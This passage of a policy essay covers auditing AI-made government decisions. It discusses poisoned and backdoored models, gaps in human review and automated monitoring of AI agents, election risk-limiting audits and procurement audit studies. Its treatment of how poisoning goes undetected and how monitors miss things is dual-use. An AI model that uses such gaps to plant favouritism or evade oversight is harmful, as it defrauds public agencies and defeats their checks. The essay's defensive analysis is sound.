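| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

If the ratings had been random, about one of the seven conversations in the first row would have been poisoned instead of five. Lamerton and Roger call the method reliable, which is a strong claim for such small counts. At the highest dose, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the screening model also probably failed to give its top rating to more than half of them.

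A defender may need to find only one poisoned conversation, however. If it names the politician the model favours, auditors learn what they had to know before their questions worked at all. Screening the data and questioning the model therefore work better together than either does alone. Lamerton and Roger recommend combining data screening with inspection of the model's internals, though they didn't test the inspection.

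Their poison was also easy to notice because it encouraged political violence. By contrast, a past tender whose mark is four points too high looks like any other tender. To find it, someone would have to compare the marks in the training data with the evaluators' original records. A ministry can do this for its own tenders, but not for the data behind a base model it has licensed.

The share of poisoned data was far larger than an outside attacker might need. A random sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly contain none of the 250 poisoned ones that Souly and colleagues planted, so a developer would have to screen the entire collection. Screening training data also can't reveal tampering done elsewhere, such as a line added to the system prompt.

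### What an official's signature is worth

Many governments rely on an official to approve each decision. This reduces the incentive to tamper only if the official would refuse to sign a corrupted decision.

Suppose the model in the one-city example makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which the supplier has corrupted. Officials reject 20 and sign the other 980. If the 20 include eight of the corrupted recommendations, only a fifth of the corrupted ones take effect, and the supplier expects to lose €82,500. If officials instead reject 20 sound recommendations and sign all 10 corrupted ones, the supplier expects to make €67,500. The model's overall effective authority is 98% in both cases, so s in the payoff formula should be the share of corrupted recommendations that take effect, which may be much higher or lower than the overall figure.

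In that example, officials have to reject more than 36% of the corrupted recommendations to make the attack unprofitable. If 20 cities share the model, officials have to reject almost 97%. Each rejection might also lead someone to ask why the model made such a strange recommendation, which would increase the attacker's risk. But an official who thinks the recommendation is an ordinary mistake will correct it without investigating.

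### Do officials catch bad advice?

Laws often assume that human reviewers will notice when an algorithm goes wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must be free to use their own judgment, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can comply with the first kind of rule by adding an official who approves everything. None of the seven documents that require meaningful involvement defines it precisely.

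Green then compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule the software that assesses defendants, but typically in ways that make outcomes worse, such as jailing people it recommended for release. Green argues that oversight rules can also do harm by making a faulty system seem safe and shifting blame to the official who signed off on its advice.

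This research mostly concerns accidental errors. A corrupted recommendation may be harder to catch, because the attacker can choose cases where the wrong answer looks reasonable. For example, reviewers would not be surprised if a model recommended the second-best bidder in a close tender.

A more recent experiment tested whether reviewers notice bias in the advice they receive. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

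Rejecting 45% of recommendations would still turn the supplier's expected profit in the one-city example into a loss of about €17,000, but with 20 cities the supplier would expect to make €1.9 million. These reviewers also rejected fair advice just as often, and an agency is unlikely to keep paying for a model whose advice its staff reject nearly half the time.

People don't always trust a machine more than another person. In two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Participants in the second experiment were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Officials might likewise be quicker to accept a corrupted award if it went to a company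 they already thought well of.

### When review works

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives them a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the workers overrode many of the wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. The workers were deciding real cases, so the study is more relevant to government than a laboratory task would be.

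Judges vary in how closely they follow software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and other studies in which people often overrode the advice. It also cites research in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges apparently used information the algorithm lacked, since a model given the same information predicted their decisions better.

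An agency can influence how well its reviewers do. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, earlier studies found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on automated advice, while being accountable to others for their decisions makes them rely on it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that interface design matters, and suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. A ministry that wants real scrutiny would therefore give officials enough time and hold them responsible for what they sign. It could also have them assess each bid themselves before seeing the model's score. These measures make each decision slower and more expensive, which weakens the usual reasons for buying the model.

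### More decisions than anyone can read

Some officials already think they can't afford human review. At a Washington conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said cutbacks had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back.

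Rojas's conditions were that agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where an agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. These measures limit what an agent can reach, but they wouldn't reveal that it was favouring someone in decisions it was allowed to make. Rojas was describing his own view of his agency's resources, and not everyone at the event shared it. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

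AI companies have gone further in replacing human review of their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from the companies' published figures that people review less than 0.01% of what these agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, 0.001% to 0.01% of the records of agents' coding work go to a person.

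These figures show how small a share of the work people can end up reviewing when agents produce more than they can follow. They aren't directly comparable to a government's, because the companies are looking for agents that misbehave during research and engineering, and the monitors try to select the transcripts most worth reading. If officials read a random 0.01% of the two million daily decisions that a vendor claims for its system in the UAE, they would read 200 a day. If an attacker had altered one decision in 10,000, the officials would come across an altered one about every 50 days, and would then have to recognise it.

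Automated monitors can respond much faster. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A surge of alarms could also overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to read 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear, though they concede that staff could probably work faster in an emergency. A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, especially if both come from the same base model.

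Nobody has published a test of how well these companies' human reviewers perform. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws, such as a backdoored code change, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. A ministry could add recommendations that favour the wrong bidder to its officials' ordinary work and, if an official signed one, cancel it before the award took effect. Such tests would probably overstate reviewers' performance somewhat, because reviewers who suspect a test tend to look more carefully.

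## What do elections teach about results produced by software?

Researchers have studied attacks on vote counting more closely than attacks on any other binding decision. Machines count most American ballots, and parties, foreign governments and local factions may want to change the result. The losing side also has to accept the count, so it isn't enough for officials to trust the company that made the machines. Computer scientists and statisticians have therefore looked for ways to check a result without first proving that the software hasn't been rigged. The work on undetectable backdoors suggests that such proof may not be available.

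### Counting the people who have to know

In 2006 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *The Machinery of Democracy*. Its task force of computer scientists and election experts had collected more than 120 possible attacks on three kinds of voting system and wanted to rank them by difficulty. For each attack, the task force counted the informed participants, meaning people whose help the attack needs and who know enough about it to stop or expose it. A technician who unknowingly installs a corrupted update doesn't count. Monetary cost is a poor guide to difficulty because a campaign for statewide office can spend millions and could afford most of the attacks.

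The task force imagined a close race for governor in an invented state and estimated how many informed participants each attack would need to change the winner. Old-fashioned fraud needs many. For example, an attacker who had to shift 50,000 votes would need to bribe 500 poll workers if each could safely alter 100. Some attacks on the software needed only one to three informed participants, because the staff who deliver, install and run the program unknowingly do the rest.

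Any participant who knows about the plot might expose it, as any of the bribed officials might in the 20-city example. With the same 5% risk per person, a plot with three people would have a 14% chance of exposure, and one with 500 would almost certainly be exposed. The number of people involved doesn't have to rise with the importance of the election, because the same corrupted program can miscount a race for mayor or for president.

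The measure leaves out how hard it is to find people with the necessary access. An attacker can approach thousands of poll workers, but very few people had Eddie Tipton's access to the lottery's code. It is still useful to ask how many people would have to know about a change to a procurement model before it could decide a contract. If the answer is one, the agency has a problem that testing can't fully solve.

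### Results that don't depend on trusting the program

Also in 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST proposed that election authorities prefer voting systems they called software-independent and avoid those that aren't. A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software, whether an accident or deliberate tampering, can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome (Rivest and Wack, 2006, *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*).

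A touchscreen voting machine that keeps only electronic records has no record independent of its software. If the program records a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount will repeat the error. With a paper ballot, the voter makes a record before the counting software runs. A corrupted scanner can misread the ballot but can't change it, so people can check the machine's count against the paper without having to find a backdoor or understand the program.

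A paper record that a machine prints for the voter is weaker evidence than a ballot the voter marks by hand. Lindeman and Stark point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) that voters may not check the printout and that printers jam or run out of paper. If a machine records and prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the paper will match the electronic record even though both are wrong.

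Software independence makes an error detectable, but someone still has to look for it. The Brennan Center's task force concluded that paper records add little security unless officials routinely check them against the machine count.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Counting every ballot by hand would check the machine's result, but this is slow and usually unnecessary. The statistician Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit, in which auditors examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that result replaces the machine's.

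The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop too early when the reported winner is wrong. *Auditing Elections* explains that with a limit of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance of a full hand count if that count would show a different winner. The chance that the final result is wrong, which people sometimes confuse with the risk limit, is usually much lower, because most reported results are right and the audit can't make a correct one wrong.

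The most efficient version compares individual ballots with the machine's reading of them. Officials carry it out in this order:

1. They check that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots, and make a list of how many ballots each box contains.
2. They fix the machine's reading of every ballot and confirm that these readings add up to the reported totals.
3. They generate random numbers in public, often by rolling dice to start a published algorithm, so that nobody can predict which ballots the audit will examine.
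4. They retrieve the chosen ballots and read them by eye.
5. They compare each reading with the machine's. An error that favoured the reported winner means they must examine more ballots, while an error that hurt the winner means they can examine somewhat fewer.
6. They stop when the sample is large enough for the errors found, or else count everything.

The city of Merced, California, audited its 2011 mayoral election in this way. Its voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so the county scanned all 7,120 of them and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote separate software to interpret the scans. The county posted his software's readings online before the audit, which let anyone check that they didn't change afterwards. Four people each contributed two digits to the starting number for the random draw. Auditors then examined 198 ballots, and all of them matched the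 software's readings. Wang's software had found the same winner as the official system, so confirming its result also confirmed the official one.

### Why 62 ballots can be enough

The sample can be small because of how much an attacker has to change. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by a margin *m*, measured as a share of all ballots cast. If B actually won, the machines' errors must have exaggerated A's lead by at least *m*. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to that lead, by taking a vote from B and giving it to A, so at least *m*/2 of the ballots must contain an error. With a reported margin of 10%, that is at least one ballot in 20.

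If the result is wrong, a randomly drawn ballot has at most a 1 − *m*/2 chance of showing no error. The chance of drawing *n* ballots in a row without finding an error is at most (1 − *m*/2)^*n*. The audit can stop when this falls to the risk limit, written α. For small margins, that happens at about

**n = 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m**

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a 5% risk limit, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the sample is about 6.0 divided by the margin. Lindeman and Stark's rule includes a safety factor of 1.039, without which a single vote switched from the loser to the winner would force a full hand count. This raises the figure to 6.2 divided by the margin. At the 10% limit that Lindeman and Stark use in their examples, it is 4.8 divided by the margin.

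| Reported margin | Ballots to check at a 10% risk limit | Ballots to check at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 62 |
| 5% | 96 | 124 |
| 2% | 240 | 310 |
| 1% | 480 | 620 |
| 0.2% | 2,400 | 3,100 |

These figures assume that the auditors find no errors. At a 5% margin and a 10% risk limit, they must check 28 more ballots if they find one that the machine counted for the winner but should have left uncounted, and 140 more if they find a vote switched from the loser to the winner.

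The number of ballots cast doesn't appear in the formula. A town and a state with the same percentage margin need roughly the same sample, because an attacker would have had to corrupt the same share of the ballots in each to change the result. The sample grows as the margin shrinks, doubling when the margin is halved.

Some voting systems can't report how they read each ballot, so auditors can check only whether a sample as a whole favours the reported winner, which usually takes far more ballots. For a candidate with 52% of the vote in a two-way race, auditors would expect to examine 3,860 ballots at a 10% risk limit, compared with 120 if they could check the machine's reading of each one. A landslide can still be confirmed with few ballots. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of 13.7 million ballots, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that a sample of about 97 would have been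 enough.

The formula also shows that auditing can grow much more slowly than the value of stealing an election. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the risk limit, so lowering the limit from 10% to 0.1% only triples the sample. With a 1% margin, it would grow from 480 ballots to about 1,400. In the payoff formula, the attacker's chance of success would be 100 times as small, which would offset a prize 100 times as valuable. By contrast, Budish found that Bitcoin's security costs must rise in proportion to what an attacker could steal.

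An audit protects the result only while the paper ballots can be trusted. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of getting past the audit would do better to replace ballots or bribe whoever guards them. Once the chance is that low, sampling more ballots adds little protection.

### From Merced to whole states

In November 2020 Georgia audited its presidential election. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, a margin so small that officials decided to count all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. The hand count put Biden ahead by 12,284 votes, close to the 12,670 in the result the state certified. By the formula above, if officials could have matched each ballot to the machine's reading of it and had found no errors, they would have needed to examine only about 2,500 ballots at a 5% risk limit.

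The Georgia audit confirmed the winner without anyone having to inspect the voting machines' code. It also found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their first count because of staff mistakes, not tampering. However, many Georgia voters had used touchscreens that printed their ballots. The hand count established what was printed on the ballots, but not how many voters had checked them.

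In 2012, when Lindeman and Stark described the method, no American state required it. Colorado carried out the first regular statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and by the mid-2020s several other states, including Georgia, Rhode Island and Virginia, had put such audits into law. Many others still checked a fixed share of precincts or machines. California's traditional rule, for example, has each county hand-count the votes in 1% of its precincts. A fixed percentage can be more than is needed after a landslide and too little to confirm the result of a close race.

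### An election official lets an outsider in

Tina Peters ran elections as the clerk of Mesa County, in western Colorado. She was in charge of protecting the voting system, but decided to get round its protections. After Trump lost in 2020, she looked for proof of the false theory that voting machines had been used to cheat him. *People v. Peters*, a Colorado Court of Appeals opinion by Judge Tow (2026), summarises the evidence from her trial.

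In the spring of 2021, state officials and the supplier, Dominion Voting Systems, were preparing to update the county's election software. The state refused a request to let members of the public attend, allowed only authorised staff into the room, and suggested that people watch the security video afterwards.

Peters told her staff that Gerald Wood, who worked for neither the county nor the state, was a new administrative assistant. At her request, the county gave him a badge that opened the area with the election equipment. Another outsider, Conan Hayes, then used the badge and posed as Wood. On Peters's orders, her deputy had the cameras in the room turned off a week before the update. Hayes copied the election server the day before the update and again after it, and Peters secretly filmed the update on her phone. A couple of months later, images from a video appeared online, one of which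 showed the county's confidential passwords, and the state began to investigate.

Only a handful of the people involved in the breach needed to know what was happening. The county employee who set up Wood's computer access and the state employee who installed the software both testified that they wouldn't have done so if they had known the truth. The safeguards included a list of approved names, a restricted badge and cameras. But the clerk's office supplied the names, requested the badge and controlled the cameras, so one official could get around all of them.

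According to the court, Hayes copied the software and didn't change any votes. A later attacker can still study the copy for weaknesses. If Hayes had altered the counting program, officials could have compared its results with the paper ballots, which Colorado keeps for 25 months. But county clerks are also responsible for storing those ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, an audit "might be mere theater". *Risk-Limiting Audits*, Fryklund's Carter Center guide for election observers, also requires a complete chain of custody, which is a record of who has held the ballots at every stage. An agency that uses AI has the same weakness if one administrator runs the model and also stores the applications that auditors would check its results against.

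In 2024 a jury convicted Peters of seven of ten charges, including three counts of attempting to influence a public servant. The judge sentenced her to six months in jail followed by eight years and three months in prison. President Trump pardoned her in December 2025, but the appeals court ruled in April 2026 that a president can't pardon crimes under state law. The court upheld all seven convictions but ordered a new sentence, because the judge had punished Peters partly for what she said about election fraud.

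In May, before that happened, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, shortened her sentence to about four years and four months and made her eligible for release on June 1. He called the original sentence "extremely unusual and lengthy" for a first-time offender (PBS, *Colorado Gov. Polis commutes ex-election clerk Tina Peters' sentence after Trump pressure*). Polis told Peters that he had considered only the circumstances of her case, but Riccardi (2026) reported in *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence* that the president had successfully pressured him. By August she was on parole, with no condition that kept her from working in elections, and an official in a California county had announced plans to hire her (Slevin, 2026, *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again*).

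Peters wasn't after money, so a larger fine might not have deterred her. Her case also shows that the penalty term in the payoff formula can shrink after a conviction if an attacker has powerful allies. The president could campaign for her release but couldn't erase the convictions, because the state had prosecuted her under its own laws. An agency that relies on the threat of prosecution should therefore consider who could call off a prosecution.

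### Which public decisions resemble a ballot?

Election audits depend on two features of a paper ballot. The first, which Lindeman and Stark state as an assumption, is that each ballot has a correct interpretation under rules that officials settle before the audit. The second is that the voter makes the record before the software acts. Some decisions that governments might give to AI have both features, but others have only one or neither.

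| Decision | Is there a right answer? | Does a record exist before the software acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hand-marked ballots | Yes, except for a few unclear marks | Yes, the ballots |
| Awarding a contract to the lowest qualified bidder | Yes | Yes, the sealed bids |
| Renewing a licence if the holder has paid and is insured | Yes | Yes, at the bank and the insurer |
| Granting a benefit after an AI agent interviews the claimant about income | Yes | Not necessarily |
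| Scoring the quality of a proposal | Only within limits | Yes, the proposal |
| Drawing lottery numbers by computer | No | No |

The lowest-bidder contract and the licence renewal are the easiest decisions to protect. An auditor can open the original bids, rank them by price and see whether the right company won. This check works whether a clerk, a fixed program or a poisoned model chose the winner. Many tax and benefit decisions can be checked in the same way. If officials had compared a random sample of Australia's Robodebt debts with payslips, they would have found the error without examining the program.

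The benefit interview has a right answer, because the claimant either earned a certain amount or didn't. But if the agent asks the questions and records the replies, a corrupted agent can falsify the evidence along with the decision. A touchscreen voting machine that keeps no paper record has the same problem. The agency could send claimants a written copy of their answers to confirm before it decides, though some will confirm it without reading it, as some voters do with printed ballots. An employer's payroll record would be better evidence because the agent has no part in making it.

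Hot Lotto is the extreme case. An honest draw could have produced any set of numbers, so no auditor could have shown from the numbers alone that a draw was rigged. Some lotteries solve this by drawing numbered balls in front of witnesses, because there is nothing to check the result against afterwards.

Discretionary decisions are harder to check than vote counts. Two honest evaluators might give a proposal 70 and 78 points. If a model gives it 76, neither has shown that the model is wrong. Election officials can write rules for unclear marks before an audit, and those rules will settle nearly every ballot. A scoring guide can narrow the disagreement about a proposal but is unlikely to remove it.

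Auditors can still look for a pattern by having a panel score a company's past proposals, and those of its competitors, without seeing the model's marks. If the model marked that company's proposals five points higher than the panel did on average, but gave its competitors about the same marks as the panel, investigators would have good reason to look for tampering. This could take many proposals, and it wouldn't establish who should have won any particular tender. A hand count of ballots both reveals a wrong result and corrects it, but the panel could only reveal one with much confidence. The panel might also share the model's bias toward a well-known company and so fail to detect it.

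Even decisions with a right answer and a good record are harder to check by sampling than ballots, because an attacker can profit from altering just one. An election combines all the ballots into one result, so an attacker has to corrupt enough of them to overcome the margin. A benefits agency makes thousands of separate decisions. If an attacker altered one decision in 10,000, a random sample of 62 would have only a 0.6% chance of including an altered one. An agency can still do as election auditors do, deciding in advance how much undetected tampering it will risk and checking until the evidence is strong enough, but it will need larger samples than they do.

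An agency can make some discretionary decisions more like ballots by separating facts from judgments. An auditor can check records to see whether a bidder holds a safety certificate or has built a bridge before, but the quality of its design remains a judgment. If more of the score came from facts, a tampered model would have less room to favour a bidder unnoticed, but the agency might have to choose a worse design from a company with better paperwork. Corrupt officials could also write the factual requirements to suit one bidder, and if the model applied them correctly, an audit of its decisions would find no errors.

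## What do audits of public purchasing show about manipulation and deterrence?

Most public decisions leave no record as easy to check as a box of ballots, so governments rely on purchasing rules and auditors to keep officials honest. Economists have measured how people respond to both. Their studies help test the payoff formula's assumptions that people manipulate decisions when the rules leave them room to, and that a greater risk of getting caught deters them.

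### Contracts priced just under the limit

From July 2006, officials at Czech public bodies who expected a contract to be worth less than a set amount could invite at least five companies of their choice to bid, instead of opening the tender to everyone. The officials estimated the value themselves before the tender began.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then clustered just below the new limits, mostly in construction and services. In an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), they counted 581 more construction contracts in that range than they would otherwise expect. With goods and services, the excess came to 1,364 contracts, or about 11% of those awarded under the simplified procedure. Officials were evidently responding to the rule, because contracts kept clustering at the legal limit between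 2007 and 2010 even as inflation changed the cost of the same building work.

Until 2014, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates, and nobody kept a record of the holders. The chance that a manipulated contract went to a company with such untraceable owners tripled. According to the draft, these companies' share of construction contracts just below the limit rose by about three percentage points. When they won one, the final price was about nine points higher, relative to the official estimate, than when a company with known owners did. Some officials may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork of an open tender, but that would give them no reason to pay more to a company that hides its owners. The pattern is only indirect evidence of corruption and doesn't prove that anyone took a bribe for a particular contract.

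Hungary made a similar change, and *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found that buyers there also manipulated contract values to avoid auctions. The extra freedom raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors and benefited companies with connections. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found that officials in Colombia stayed under the limit by reducing a contract's value or dividing it into several smaller contracts.

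A government might well let a model award small contracts alone and require an official's approval for large ones. The purchasing studies suggest that people would then find ways to bring large contracts under the limit. If the model also estimated each contract's value, an attacker could tamper with the estimates to keep officials from seeing the awards. An attacker could also split contracts to steer a large sum through a model that can approve only small contracts.

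Palguta and Pertold suggest that oversight bodies with limited resources should first investigate contracts whose values bunch below a limit. Auditors could check a model's decisions the same way, using only a list of contract values and without access to the model.

### When freedom improves results

Discretion is one of the causes of corruption in Klitgaard's formula, but honest officials can use it to avoid bad contractors. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, studied Italian public works, where buyers had to hold an open auction for contracts above a certain value but could more easily choose whom to invite for smaller ones. With more discretion, the same company was more likely to win repeatedly, but the measured results were no worse and may have been better. This remained true after accounting for corruption and the efficiency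 of the courts in each region.

Repeated wins are weak evidence of bribery or tampering, because a buyer will rehire a builder that has proved reliable as well as one that bribes the buyer.

The Italian study compares contracts just above and just below the limit and treats them as otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold point out that this assumption fails when officials choose which contracts fall below the limit. If Italian buyers also chose, the contracts below the limit may have been easier jobs, and the study would make discretion look better than it is.

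Corruption may also account for only a small part of government waste. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, found that some Italian public bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent standard goods. They distinguished active waste, which benefits the official who makes the decision, from passive waste, which benefits no official and can result from red tape. More than 80% of the waste was passive.

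Passive waste, which involves no corruption, is a reason to delegate some purchasing to an AI model despite the risk of tampering. Suppose a government wastes €100 million a year on standard goods, €80 million of it passively and €20 million through corruption. A model that eliminated half the passive waste would save €40 million, twice what corruption had cost. The benefit may be smaller for construction, where prices are harder to compare and more of the waste might be corrupt. Passive waste is also common enough to give an attacker cover, because most overpayments that auditors find will be mistakes.

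### An audit for every village road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether more audits reduce theft where officials might be able to bribe the auditors. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with government money in 2003 and 2004. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers.

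The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages and had those villages told, before construction began, that an audit was certain. The other 325 villages faced the usual 4% chance of an audit.

To measure theft, Olken sent his own engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because builders always lose some material, the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent.

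In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Estimates of the effect ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the analysis, and the smallest could have been due to chance. Olken settled on about eight points, a reduction of roughly 30%.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused this reduction. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

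Nearly a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure. In half the villages, for example, the team hadn't kept its daily spending ledger properly. A missing receipt doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case. Officials had more reason to fear their neighbours, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

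The chance of an audit is therefore not the same as *d*, the chance that investigators catch the attacker, because an audit must also produce evidence that leads to a penalty. Suppose investigators can catch the supplier in the one-city example only through an audit, and one audit in ten produces enough evidence. If the model's scores decide the outcome, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% still leaves the supplier with an expected profit of €97,500, down from €126,300. To make tampering unprofitable when an audit is certain, 42.5% of audits would have to produce enough evidence.

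Auditing every project may not be the best use of money. Each Indonesian audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468. The total cost rises in proportion to the number of audits, but Olken thought that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the deterrence.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) summarises a Brazilian experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that gives some support to this idea. The federal government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of their purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The two experiments measured different things, but a one-in-four chance of an audit was evidently enough to change behaviour.

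### Jobs for relatives

The Indonesian auditors checked the accounts and the construction, but not who got the jobs. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in villages where an audit was certain than in other villages. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was 14 points. Both differences are large, since only 30% of the households surveyed had someone working on the project.

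Officials may have replaced theft with favours that the auditors wouldn't notice. They may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard under scrutiny. Olken leaned toward the first explanation, partly because relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he considered the evidence only suggestive.

If auditors checked only whether a model scored bids correctly, a corrupt official could similarly switch to manipulating a part of the purchase they didn't check, for example by letting the winning bidder raise its price after signing the contract.

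### Can the public do the auditors' work?

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the projects themselves. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others, it added anonymous comment forms. The invitations increased attendance by about 40%, but neither measure clearly reduced the total amount missing.

The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but not missing materials. Olken's explanation is that workers who came to the meetings were defending their own pay, while no individual villager lost much from a thinner layer of gravel. Comment forms reduced the total amount missing when schools handed them out, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given them to people who supported the project.

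*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared where auditors were also coming. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors, so an agency that announces audits might receive fewer complaints.

Complaints would also reveal some kinds of tampering much better than others. A company that loses a tender has a strong reason to object, as does a person wrongly refused a benefit. But if someone altered a model to grant benefits to people who didn't qualify, the cost would be spread across all taxpayers, and no single person would have a reason to complain. Agencies need auditors most for such decisions. The experience with the comment forms suggests that complaints shouldn't go through the office that runs the model.

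### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has used random audits on a much larger scale. In 2003 its federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams to check how each had spent federal money. By February 2015 the teams had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared first-time and previously audited municipalities drawn in the same audit lottery. Because the draws were random, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a previous audit. Mismanagement, such as careless filing, was no lower, which suggests that the earlier audits had made officials more honest without making them more competent.

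Audits had a lasting effect even though a previous audit didn't make another one more likely. Avis and colleagues explain this by the mayors' uncertainty. The comptroller held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, so mayors couldn't know their chances of an audit and judged them partly from experience. Corruption also fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality audited in places with a local AM radio station, while places without local media showed no such effect.

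Audits also made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for misconduct 20% more likely, although the absolute increase was only half a percentage point. Using a mathematical model of mayors' and voters' choices, Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal penalties and similar consequences, and much less to elections. In the Indonesian villages, where prosecutions were rare, elections seemed to matter more. An agency that audits its AI model's decisions should therefore not expect much deterrence if neither prosecutors nor voters act on the findings.

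Avis and colleagues looked for signs that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption. Previously audited municipalities hadn't switched between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or moved spending to areas where corruption is harder to detect. The researchers couldn't completely rule out better concealment, but mayors had trouble predicting which programmes auditors would examine, whereas the Indonesian villagers knew what the auditors would check. If an agency randomly chooses which parts of the process to audit, as well as which decisions, an attacker will have a harder time finding a safe place to tamper.

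Random timing probably also helps. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption only temporarily, according to a study by Bobonis, Camara Fuertes and Schwabe that Avis and colleagues discuss. Unlike Brazilian mayors, Puerto Rican politicians could anticipate the audits. An insider who can swap a model for an afternoon could use a published audit schedule to restore the approved version before the auditors arrived.

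### Deterring the people behind a model

Indonesian officials stole less once they knew that auditors were coming. Punishment can't deter a model with a backdoor, so the model will keep favouring the same bidder however many audits the agency announces. Audits can deter tampering only if the people who could tamper with the model know, before they act, that audits are coming.

The villages in Olken's study heard about their audits before they bought any materials. Before anyone starts building a model, a ministry could likewise tell its staff, suppliers and bidders how it will audit the model's decisions, because a later announcement can't deter someone who has already planted a backdoor.

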